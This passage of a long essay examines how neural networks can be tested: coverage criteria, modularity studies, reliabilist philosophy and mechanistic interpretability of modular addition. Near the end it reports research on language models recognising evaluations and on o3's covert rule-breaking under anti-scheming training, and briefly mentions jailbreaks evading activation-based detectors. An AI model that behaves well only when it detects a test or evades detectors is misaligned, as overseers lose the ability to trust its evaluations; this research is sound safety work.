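Aviation guidance holds the most critical programs to a stricter standard, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which NASA developed. For each decision in the code, the tests have to show that every condition can change the outcome on its own. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of the form "(A or B) and C", for which four tests are enough. Two of them keep B false and C true and change only A, so the change in outcome must come from A. Other pairs do the same for B and C.

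A neural network's code runs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so almost any test gives full statement coverage. Researchers therefore count neurons instead of lines. Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Ma and colleagues refined it in 2018, and Sun and colleagues adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) to neural networks.

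Usman, Sun and colleagues measured all of these criteria on several networks in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022). The table gives their results for ResNet20, a small image classifier, on the standard CIFAR-10 test set.

| Criterion | What the tests have to cover | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Each element, with an activation above 0 | 100 |
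| K-multisection coverage | Each of 1,000 equal sections of an element's activation range in training | 71.2 |
| Top-k coverage | Each element, as one of the 10 most active in its layer | 65.1 |
| Boundary coverage | The regions above and below each element's training range | 5.6 |
| Strong activation coverage | The region above each element's training range | 6.5 |
| Sign-sign coverage (from MC/DC) | Each pair of linked units in neighbouring layers, with a change of sign in the first and in the second | 24.7 |

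Neuron coverage is too easy to achieve. The tests reached 100% coverage on a network that labels only 68.7% of the same pictures correctly, and once coverage is full, the criterion can't be used to tell whether another test set is better. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold, falling from 99.2% at 0.5 to 14% at 0.75. The top-*k* figure is doubtful because the reported coverage falls to 3.9% when *k* is 1,000, although increasing *k* can't reduce coverage.

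Sign-sign coverage is harder to achieve, but it doesn't reproduce what makes MC/DC useful. It requires two inputs between which one element in a layer changes sign, the others in that layer keep theirs, and an element in the next layer also changes sign. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the three elements of a layer have values before ReLU of 0.4, 0 and −0.1 for one input and −1, 2 and −1 for another. Only the first changes sign, since zero counts as positive. An element in the next layer goes from 0.8 to −14, so the criterion treats the first element as having independently affected it, even though the second also changed, from 0 to 2.

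The arithmetic doesn't support that. The weights from the three elements are 2, −7 and 1. After ReLU, the first input gives 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the second gives −7 × 2 = −14, so all of the −14 comes from the second element, whose sign stayed the same. If only the first element had switched off, the result would have been 0, which doesn't count as a change of sign. In software, a condition is either true or false, so holding the others fixed isolates its effect, but an activation can keep its sign and still change by any amount.

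### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Adding inputs of any kind to a test set tends to raise its coverage. Early researchers saw coverage rise when they added adversarial examples, but this didn't justify their conclusion that coverage measures how well a test set exposes errors. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, started with 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that gave 58.5% k-multisection coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.8%, and adding 5,000 ordinary pictures instead raised it to 64.5%.

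They then held test set size constant. For nine pairs of network and dataset, they built 500 test sets of each size, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions, and calculated the rank correlation between coverage and the adversarial share. This correlation runs from −1 to 1, and they called anything below 0.4 weak. Using every suitable attack on each network gave 29 comparisons per coverage criterion. K-multisection coverage had a positive correlation of at least 0.4 in one comparison and a significant negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage did best, with a positive correlation of at least 0.4 in five.

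Different coverage criteria could produce correlations with opposite signs on the same inputs. For a network that steers a car, the researchers made adversarial inputs by blocking parts of the picture. The correlation was −0.99 for k-multisection coverage and 0.81 for strong activation coverage.

Sign-sign coverage takes so long to compute that Chen and colleagues tested it on only one network, a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, with one attack and 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs. Its correlation with the share of adversarial inputs in a test set was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial inputs, the opposite of what the criterion's users would hope for. One network and one attack can't show that this holds generally.

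When the test sets contained only ordinary pictures, no criterion reached a correlation of 0.4 with the error rate on any network. This is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems, because all the test sets were random samples from the same pool and so had nearly equal error rates. For a network with 91.45% accuracy, the error rate in samples of 1,000 has a standard deviation of only about 0.9 points, which leaves little variation for any measure to predict.

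A related measure, surprise coverage, did better at first. It measures how much each test input's activations differ from those of the training data, and counts how much of the range of differences the tests cover. One version's correlation with the adversarial share was at least 0.4 for five of the nine pairs. But users must choose an upper limit for the range, to exclude irrelevant inputs. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to leave out the most surprising 10%, the correlation for one network fell from 0.71 to −0.86.

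### Counting faults instead of errors

The share of errors may be the wrong thing to measure. If a network misreads 50 nearly identical pictures for the same reason, a tester who has seen the first error learns little from the other 49. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) therefore grouped each network's errors by the content of the pictures and by the correct and predicted labels. They counted each group as one fault and found between 85 and 187 faults per network.

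Retraining two networks on 85% of the errors in one group raised their accuracy on the remaining errors in that group from zero to 67% and 69% on average, compared with 28% and 30% on the other groups. This suggests that the groups reflect different causes, though they aren't perfectly separate.

The researchers then compared seven criteria across six network-dataset pairs and five test set sizes, for a total of 210 configurations. In each, they drew 60 random test sets of ordinary pictures and correlated coverage with the number of faults found. Only 18 of the 210 correlations were positive and statistically significant. Chance would produce about five, so coverage may be slightly informative about faults, but no criterion had a significant positive correlation in more than five of its 30 configurations.

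A measure that ignores the network did better. Geometric diversity describes each picture by a list of features from a separate, pretrained network and calculates

det(VVᵀ)

where each row of V holds one picture's features. This is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two rows of length 1 at an angle of 30 degrees it is 0.25, and at a right angle it is 1, so a set of similar pictures gets a low score. Its correlation with the number of faults was positive and significant in all 30 configurations.

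That result deserves some caution, because the correlations for four of the six pairs were between 0.25 and 0.39, which Chen and colleagues would class as weak. The features that measure diversity also helped to define the faults, so diverse test sets might automatically contain more groups of pictures. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this on two networks by grouping all the pictures, right and wrong. They found that test sets with more groups didn't contain more faults, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Neither diversity nor coverage predicted the plain error rate in their preliminary experiments. Still, a tester who has to choose a few hundred pictures to label has better reason to make them varied than to maximise coverage.

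### Why the analogy fails, and what coverage can still do

Code coverage helps find faults because a faulty line of code tends to fail for many of the inputs that reach it. Elements of a neural network don't have separate roles the way lines of code do. Adversarial examples show that two almost identical pictures can produce similar activations but different labels, so testing one gives little information about the other. More varied pictures don't necessarily exercise more of the network either. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found a significant positive correlation between diversity and coverage in only 13 of 175 configurations.

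Code coverage is also a weaker basis for the analogy than it may appear. According to earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite, its correlation with finding faults in Java programs is only low to moderate when the number of tests is held constant. Aviation engineers still require it, mainly because low coverage reveals a gap in the tests.

Defenders of structural coverage can make a similar argument for networks. Usman and colleagues expect certifiers to prefer criteria that resemble established ones, and they propose using coverage to find parts of a network that the tests have hardly exercised. Their tool also counts how many tests activate each element, since a single activation may not reveal much. In a small network that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a runway, about a third of the elements stayed inactive across all 7,386 test images. Either those elements do nothing, in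 which case the developer could remove them, or the images leave out conditions that would activate them. Low boundary coverage suggests that the tests closely resemble the training data and contain little evidence about shifted inputs.

This defence supports using low coverage as a warning, but not treating high coverage as evidence of reliability or using coverage to choose between networks, which Usman and colleagues also suggest.

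Work on language models has moved towards using coverage to monitor single inputs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, found that jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training, activate clearly different sets of elements from ordinary prompts. They used this difference to detect jailbreak prompts as they arrive. Like SelfChecker, such a monitor needs to be checked on inputs unlike those used to build it. An attacker who knows about the detector may also be able to write a jailbreak prompt that produces ordinary-looking activations.

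## Whether a network divides into parts that can be checked separately

Coverage measures count a network's elements without considering what each one does. If groups of elements had separate functions, a developer could check each group on its own, as engineers do with ordinary software. The argument for this approach has three premises:

1. The network divides into parts with distinct functions.
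2. A developer can specify what each part should do and test whether it does so.
3. The parts affect each other only through known interfaces.

If all three hold, the developer can infer the reliability of the whole network from tests of its parts, which could take far fewer tests. For example, if a system has two parts that each handle 1,000 different inputs, testing every combination takes a million tests, while testing the parts separately takes 2,000. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that programmers routinely verify, repair and reuse single components of ordinary software, but that these techniques don't carry over naturally to neural networks.

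Researchers use "module" to mean a part that a designer built into the architecture, a cluster of strongly connected weights, or a part whose removal harms one function but spares others. A network can have modules in one sense but not in another.

### Clusters of strongly connected weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules using only the weights. They treated each element as a point and the size of each weight, ignoring its sign, as the strength of a link. A clustering algorithm then divided the elements into 12 groups X₁ to X₁₂, and they scored the division by its normalised cut:

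n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest)/vol(Xᵢ)

Here W is the total strength of the links between a group and the rest of the network, and vol is the group's volume, the sum of the link strengths at each of its elements, so links inside the group count twice. Suppose a network has two groups, each with internal links of total strength 9, and links of total strength 2 between them. Each group has a volume of 2 × 9 + 2 = 20, so the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If half of the total link strength ran between the groups, the n-cut would be 1. A lower score means the network is easier to divide.

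Any uneven set of weights produces some clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within every layer. Large ImageNet networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, were more clusterable than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks were mixed. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were usually no more clusterable than their shuffled copies unless training had included both dropout, which switches off random elements during training, and pruning, which removes weights.

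One experiment suggests that clusters are related to function. The researchers trained networks on pictures of two digits side by side. For some networks, the correct label was the last digit of the sum, so processing the two halves separately would help. For others, both halves showed the same digit. Relative to their shuffled copies, the networks trained on sums were more clusterable than the others.

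But the score does not measure what the network computes, so a cluster may not have its own function. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) adds that two functions can share the same elements but use different weights between them. It compares the elements to wires, which carry signals but do not compute.

### Masks that isolate a function

Csordás and colleagues search for the weights that a particular function needs:

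1. Train the network and freeze its weights.
2. Choose one function, such as addition in a network that both adds and multiplies.
3. Give every weight an on-off switch. Train the switches to keep the network accurate on addition, with a penalty for each weight left on.
4. Take the weights that are still on as the module for addition.

This set of switches is called a weight mask. Training the mask might pick out weights that can do addition but that the full network doesn't depend on. So the researchers also invert the mask, which switches off exactly those weights, and check whether the network fails at addition.

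Networks that added and multiplied through the same inputs and outputs used partly separate weights for the two operations, especially in the middle layers. To test whether networks reuse a part when they need the same function twice, the researchers trained networks to calculate *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, keeping the last two digits of each sum. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs. The table shows accuracy in per cent for an ordinary layered network and for an LSTM, a network that processes its input over several time steps. Guessing would give 1%.

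| Weights left on | Layered: *a* + *b* | Layered: *c* + *d* | LSTM: *a* + *b* | LSTM: *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those for *a* + *b* | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except those for *a* + *b* | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Only those for *c* + *d* | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except those for *c* + *d* | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

The networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights, so a tester who has checked *a* + *b* still has to check *c* + *d*. A programmer would write one addition routine and call it twice, and testing that routine would count for both sums. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because a network has to send both pairs of numbers to the same place, and the weights that move the data also change it.

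They found a similar lack of reuse in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into a series of moves. The networks had learned all the commands, including combinations with "jump". The researchers then trained a mask on examples that contained "jump" only by itself. The mask removed weights that the networks needed for combinations with "jump", even though these follow the same rules as combinations with other verbs. Thorough tests of one verb are therefore weak evidence about how a network handles another.

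Masks can also expose possible shortcuts. When the researchers removed the weights that a CIFAR-10 classifier used only for aeroplanes, it labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships. Pictures of all three often have a blue background, which the remaining weights may have detected.

### Double dissociation

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see which functions suffer. If ablating part A ruins task A and spares task B, the two tasks may still depend on the same part, because task B may be easier and survive more damage. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to part A harms only task A and damage to part B harms only task B. This shows that the parts are separate, but they may still do the same thing. For example, the two sums in the table dissociate almost perfectly even though both are addition.

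Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, measure double dissociation with an index:

DDI = max(min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B), 0)

S_A and S_B are the drops in accuracy on tasks A and B when the researchers ablate that task's own part, and C_A and C_B are the drops when they ablate the other task's part. Suppose ablating part A lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task A and 10 on task B, and ablating part B lowers it by 50 points on task B and 5 on task A. The index is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

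The paper distinguishes three levels of modularity:

- Unit modularity means that the two tasks depend on different elements.
- Orthogonal modularity means that a rotation of the activations separates the tasks.
- Linear modularity means that some reversible linear map separates them, with a limit on how unevenly it may stretch different directions.

For example, suppose two elements have activations *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, and task A depends on *a* while task B depends on *b*. Ablating either element damages both tasks. But half the sum of the activations is *a*, and half their difference is *b*, so a program can calculate both, set *a* to zero and convert back. The activations are then *b* and −*b*, which preserves everything task B depends on. Apart from scale, the conversion to *a* and *b* is a rotation. If the activations were *a* + *b* and *b*, no rotation would separate the tasks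 cleanly, but a linear map would, because subtracting the second activation from the first gives *a*.

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 256 elements on eleven simple tasks. They then compared two tasks that require different computations. One is to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and the other is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which keeps its output between −1 and 1. Both kinds reached over 95% accuracy on all eleven tasks. The table gives the dissociation index.

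| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, the activity of 30% of the units varied mainly with one of the two tasks, yet unit-level ablation produced no dissociation. A researcher who examined only single units would have concluded that the network had no modules. The linear scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best from all the settings tried. The search can also miss a good division. Every rotation is a linear map, so the softplus network's linear score should be at least as high as its orthogonal score. A low index therefore does not prove that a network has no good division.

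The controls are evidence that the maps are not simply flexible enough to split any network in two. For pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, the best linear score was 0.05 with softplus and 0.002 with tanh. In a second experiment, ten tanh networks classified either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Learned maps scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.001 for random maps that stretched the activations just as unevenly and 0.01 for maps fitted to shuffled labels. These networks were about 87% accurate and guessing gives 50%, so even reducing them to guesswork would give a score of at most about 0.37.

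The evidence for vision and language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues trained maps to separate a picture's content from its style, and a sentence's meaning from its syntax. They tested the picture maps on 100 scenes, each in 100 painting styles, by looking up each picture's nearest neighbours in each subspace. In Swin-Base, an image model, neighbours in the style subspace shared the picture's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. Dividing the model by single elements gave ratios close to 1, or almost no separation. Language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters showed the same ordering. In the ResNet family of image models, however, the style subspaces retrieved style poorly.

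The paper's abstract describes these results as ablation, but the tests only retrieve similar pictures and sentences. Saha and colleagues did not remove the content subspace to see whether object recognition failed, though they name this as a next step. Their motion and colour networks show that this test matters, because a network can contain information in one form without depending on that form. A single direction in the activations predicted the strength of the motion well (R² = 0.77), and another did the same for colour (R² = 0.76), but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a point.

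### Splitting a trained classifier

Lee and colleagues tested whether a whole classifier can be replaced by smaller parts. They made one part for each label, using masks over the frozen network, and combined the parts by choosing the label with the highest score. A division had to meet three conditions:

- The combined parts disagree with the original on no more than 10% of the inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change could alter the label. The researchers used the 20% of inputs on which the original's two highest scores were closest.
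- No two parts share more than half of the elements they use between them.
- Each part is at least 30% smaller than the original.

A small language model, BERT-small, passed on a task with 14 topics. Its parts disagreed with the original model on 5.2% of the inputs near a boundary and overlapped by at most 36%. The same kind of model failed on a news task with four topics, where the disagreement was 21%. Two image classifiers for CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, also failed. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models are easier to divide than vision models, but one success in two language tasks is weak evidence for this.

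The overlap condition is necessary. The pruning method Wanda reduced disagreement to 1%, but the 14 parts it produced overlapped by up to 99.4%, so they were nearly identical copies of one network.

Even a successful division doesn't make the parts easy to specify. Each part has to detect whether a text belongs to one topic, and a developer can't write a formula for that any more than for the whole task. The parts can only be checked against the original network, so they can pass while reproducing all its errors. Smaller parts might still be quicker to verify. The paper's introduction claims this as a benefit, but its conclusion leaves the connection to verification for future work.

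### Modules built into the architecture

A designer who knows how a task divides can fix the network's parts and their connections before training. *THEIA* (Li, 2026) does this for problems that combine two statements, such as "*a* + *b* is greater than *d*" and "*a* + *b* belongs to the set S". Some inputs may be missing, so the answer can be true, false or unknown. An arithmetic module passes its output to an order module and a set module, and a logic module combines their outputs.

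Li tested one interface with pairs of "or" problems that differed only in the order module's output. The answer was true in one problem and unknown in the other. Copying the order module's output from the unknown case into the true case changed the answer to unknown in all 4,898 pairs, drawn from five training runs. The same happened in 4,719 pairs of "and" problems. So the logic module depends on this interface, at least when the order result can affect the answer.

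But each interface carries 128 numbers, which can hold more than the intended result. The order module only needs to indicate true, false or unknown, yet a linear formula could still recover the sum *a* + *b* fairly well from its output (R² of about 0.83). Another module could come to depend on this extra information, and the designer would not see that from the architecture diagram, which shows where signals pass but not everything they contain.

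Built-in modules might also reduce the differences between training runs that underspecification causes. Li trained several kinds of network on five-step chains, in which each step's result changes a running total, and tested them on 500-step chains. All the networks rounded the total to one of three values after each step, which stops small errors from building up. The table gives accuracy at 500 steps and its spread across random seeds.

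| Network computing each step | Parameters (millions) | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| THEIA | 1.5 | 99.96 | 0.04 |
| Transformer | 3.6 | 99.24 | 0.34 |
| Residual network, 8 blocks | 2.8 | about 98 | 1.4–2.0 |
| Residual network, 4 blocks | 2.8 | 86–87 | 9–19 |

THEIA's spread is about a ninth of the Transformer's, but as Li acknowledges, scores close to 100% have little room to vary. THEIA's error rate varied more in proportional terms. It ranged from 0.01% to 0.10% over five runs, a factor of ten, while the Transformer's ranged from 0.34% to 1.15%, a factor of about three. THEIA, the modular network, made far fewer errors, and that alone could explain most of its smaller spread. One of THEIA's five runs also needed a restart. Li chose the modules and the task to match each other, so the experiment can't show whether modules help when the designer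 doesn't know how a task divides.

### Inferring the whole from the parts

Testing the parts separately can make a division look better or worse than it is. In the successful division by Lee and colleagues, the worst of the 14 parts disagreed with the original on 51% of the inputs near a boundary. The combined classifier still passed because the other parts' scores compensated, so a developer who tested the parts separately would have wrongly rejected the division.

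In Li's experiment, plain layered networks matched THEIA's single-step accuracy to within 0.04 points, but after joint training on whole chains, their accuracy on chains fell to about 33% by 50 steps, no better than guessing. The joint training had changed the part that passed the earlier test. A part's operational profile also depends on the outputs of the parts before it, so changing one part can make the tests of the next unrepresentative. Even parts that rarely fail can make a long chain unreliable, because their errors compound.

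A double dissociation does not show that either part works correctly. Both parts can rely on shortcuts, and finding out how each one reaches its answers is a separate task. The softplus and tanh networks had unit-level scores of 0.59 and 0.00, yet both were over 95% accurate on every task. Saha and colleagues leave open whether modularity improves robustness or generalisation.

Separability is more useful for repairs. If a fault lies in weights that only one function needs, a developer can change or disable those weights with less risk to the other functions, but still has to retest them. For example, in the layered network that Csordás and colleagues trained, removing the weights for one sum lowered accuracy on the other sum from 100% to between 92% and 94%.

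## Whether a good track record is enough without knowing the mechanism

A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a neural network usually can't follow how the network reached it. She may know only that the network was right in most earlier cases. Philosophers disagree about whether this record is enough to justify believing the diagnosis, or whether someone also has to understand how the network works.

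### Computational reliabilism

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defends computational reliabilism, the best-known case for doing without such understanding. In outline, the argument is:

1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
2. Evidence from outside a network, such as its test results, can show that it is reliable.
3. People can therefore be justified in believing a network's output without knowing how it computed that output.

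Durán calls a process reliable if it tends to produce true outputs rather than false ones. A tendency is more than a record of past successes, because it also covers cases that haven't occurred yet. He compares networks with microscopes, which scientists trust because the makers applied the laws of optics, the users know what to look for, and colleagues can accept or reject what they report. He sorts the evidence for a network's reliability into three types of indicator:

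- Technical performance includes error rates, tests on unfamiliar data, careful handling of data, and the past success of similar methods.
- Scientific practice covers whether the system builds on sound concepts and theories, and whether people who know the subject helped to develop it.
- Social acceptance comes from debate, replication and testing by wider communities.

The same indicators can count against a system. Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses. It had warning signs that people could see without understanding the program line by line: its makers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.

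Durán's main example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using about 1,850 identity photographs. It reached an AUC of 0.954. Durán treats this as about 95% accuracy, but AUC measures how well the network ranks criminals above non-criminals. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result was not mere overfitting. A network that relied on a shortcut would also pass this check, because shuffling the labels removes any link between the shortcut and the label.

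Durán considers the network unreliable because crime is a social and legal category, and no accepted theory connects it to facial features. But by his own definition, a network that tends to be right, in new cases as well as old ones, is reliable, and its outputs justify belief. He could reply that the missing theory makes failure on other photographs likely, which is plausible, or he could require something beyond reliability. The first reply preserves his argument, but it also implies that a high test score is weak evidence of reliability when nobody can explain why the network should keep performing well.

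### The analogy with drug trials

Doctors prescribe many drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Ratti and Zuchowski's *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* examines an influential argument by the philosopher Alex John London (2019), who compares machine learning with drug development. Both rely on associations rather than known causes, proceed with little theory, and leave the inner workings opaque. A randomised trial can still show that a drug works, because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything but the treatment.

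In a 2023 trial of breast cancer screening, Lång and colleagues randomly assigned 80,033 women to have their scans read either by two people or by one person and an AI system. Cancer detection rates were similar in the two groups, and medical staff had much less work in the AI group. The trial measured how well the person and the system did together, which is what a hospital needs to know, but it doesn't show how well the system would do alone.

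Ratti and Zuchowski object that something isn't suitable for randomised trials just because it is opaque and has little theory behind it. Long experience has shown that trials work for drugs. The analogy is a reason to try something similar for networks, but it doesn't prove that this will succeed. They point out that a trial also establishes the dose, timing, patients and illness for which a drug works, and that the drug becomes less reliable the further a doctor departs from those conditions. They propose that developers collect the same kind of information for a network, including its intended users, hardware, input data and performance measures.

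The analogy therefore supports trusting a network only under stated conditions, which are harder to keep constant than they are for a drug. A tablet will contain the same molecule next year, but a developer may retrain the network, and a new scanner may change its inputs.

### Which cases a record covers

Durán reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients, had some success in the United States, but that only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark came close to the local clinicians' best judgement. Disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove that the system was wrong, but its American record was clearly not enough to establish that it would be reliable in other countries.

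Even within one hospital, a network's success rate depends on which cases are counted. Suppose it is right on 95% of all X-rays but only 70% of those of small children. For a child with a rare bone disease, the record may contain only three similar cases. Narrowing the class of cases can make the success rate more relevant to that child, but it also makes the rate less precise because fewer cases remain. Epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing the right class the generality problem.

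One answer, from Stefan Buijsman (2023), is to measure reliability over a range of cases similar to the one at hand. As Grote and colleagues explain his proposal, the range must be large enough to show that the network's success isn't accidental. But similarity is hard to define for a network, as adversarial examples show, and a tester who doesn't know which features the network uses may group the wrong cases together. So even someone who defends relying on track records has a reason to care about the mechanism.

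Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that past accuracy alone can't justify belief in a network's reliability. The record of deep learning in general isn't enough because researchers rarely report failed attempts. A single network's record is also insufficient, partly because of underspecification and partly because real data often contain many kinds of rare cases. Scientists can normally find out where a model will fail by checking how it represents its subject, but a network's opacity prevents this.

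A random test can provide evidence about rare kinds of input that it doesn't include. Suppose 1,000 rare kinds each make up one in 100,000 of the inputs in use, or 1% in total. A random test of 10,000 inputs would include about 100 rare inputs and miss about 900 of the kinds. If the network gets all 100 right, it probably handles most of the rare kinds, including most of the untested ones. The test also gives a sound estimate of the network's average error rate. But the tester can't rule out failure on one particular rare kind, which matters if that failure would be a disaster.

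Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but not in the way they are justified in trusting a thermometer, whose physical workings they understand, or an expert, whose reasoning they can question. Grote and colleagues note that he leaves open what the new kind of justification would be, apart from better tools for looking inside the networks.

A track record can also be for the wrong process if it covers only the network and not the person using it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that computational reliabilism is about a person's beliefs, so the process has to include the person. They describe a robot that helps police search a suspected bomb laboratory and labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will look again. The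 same output can lead to reliable beliefs in one user and unreliable ones in another.

Schmidt and Blatt add that the success rate a user should demand depends on how much harm an error would do. They doubt that most users can assess the evidence themselves, and expect them to rely on independent certifiers. That makes the second premise more demanding, because outside evidence helps only if somebody competent has examined it. Grote and colleagues worry that computational reliabilism relies on experts and settled standards, when people disagree about, for example, how much weight judges should give to an algorithm's risk scores. In such fields, the theory may assume the standards it is supposed to supply.

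### Right answers by luck

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) argues that a network may be reliable without its users knowing that its answers are right. His example is based on work by DeGrave and colleagues (2021). A hospital trains a network to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays, taking images of healthy patients from one collection and images of infected patients from another. The collections also differ in irrelevant ways, such as the space above the patient's shoulders, and the network learns to use this space. Even if the network remains accurate in the hospital, it may be right about a patient because of how the patient happened to stand.

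In a similar case from philosophy, someone reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14. They have a true belief and a good reason for it, but they don't know the time. Vandenburgh thinks a closer comparison is a city where one company runs 80% of the buses. Blaming that company for any bus accident would be right about 80% of the time, but a court would want evidence about the actual bus. A network's accuracy can likewise come from background statistics. If 2% of patients have a disease, a network that classifies every patient as healthy is 98% accurate but detects no cases of the disease.

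His remedy is the safety condition, under which a person knows something only if the belief could not easily have been false. For the X-ray network, a tester can ask whether the diagnosis would change if the same patient stood slightly lower. Contrastive stress tests already check for such changes without access to the weights, but someone first has to suspect that the position of the shoulders affects the diagnosis.

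A reliabilist can reply that patients benefit from correct diagnoses, however the network reaches them. If the link between posture and infection held everywhere the network was used, nobody would be harmed. Durán's version of reliabilism is closer to Vandenburgh's view, since a tendency to be right should extend to patients who stand differently. They still disagree about whether trust requires knowledge. Vandenburgh thinks it does, because we should stop inquiring only once we know the answer, and act only on what we know. That seems too strict for medicine, where doctors often have to act on probabilities. His argument is more convincing as a warning that an accidental link can disappear without notice.

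### Systems that recognise a test

The drug analogy also assumes that the thing being tested can't tell a trial from ordinary use, but a language model sometimes can. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. The models did better on tasks in which an AI agent acts over several steps. These figures measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often it does so unprompted or whether it then behaves differently.

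In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

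If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 30,000 successful trials are good evidence of how it behaves in tests but little evidence of how it behaves in use. More tests of the same kind won't fix this. Developers can make tests more realistic or, where it is safe, sample from actual use. They can also intervene inside the model. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This check required access to the model's internals, and its value depends on whether the researchers had found the right activity to suppress.

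### Recovering an algorithm from the weights

A mechanistic explanation describes how a network's weights and activations produce its output. Researchers have come closest to complete explanations for small networks with simple tasks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 gives 1. The networks learned the same kind of addition with 113 positions instead of 12.

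The network was a small transformer, the design behind most language models, in which a step called attention moves information between positions in the input. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. From the weights and activations, they recovered this procedure:

1. Turn each number *a* into a point on a circle, given by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). The frequency *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*.
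2. Combine the points for *a* and *b* into the point for their sum, using the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and the matching one for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.
4. Repeat this for several frequencies and add the scores.

The last step separates the correct answer from nearby ones. With *k* = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, so a tiny error could put the wrong answer ahead. The network mainly used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With all five weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the one that is off by one scores about −2.

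Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that a weighted sum of these cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The network fitted its training pairs early, but its test accuracy stayed low until around the 10,000th pass through the data and then rose sharply. By measuring the contribution of the key frequencies, the researchers found that the circular procedure had been forming gradually well before the rise, which test accuracy alone did not show.

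*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) has since reported the same trigonometric addition in a very different kind of network, one that generates images.

### Equal accuracy, different algorithms

Accurate networks for the same task can use different algorithms, so an explanation of one may not cover the others. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed this even for modular addition, using a clock with 59 positions and networks that varied in width and strength of attention. Some networks with perfect validation accuracy used the procedure above, called the Clock in the paper, while others used a different one called the Pizza.

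The Pizza averages the points for *a* and *b* and works out the sum from the direction of the midpoint. It doesn't need to multiply the two inputs, so it suits networks in which attention is weak. But its score for an answer contains an extra factor:

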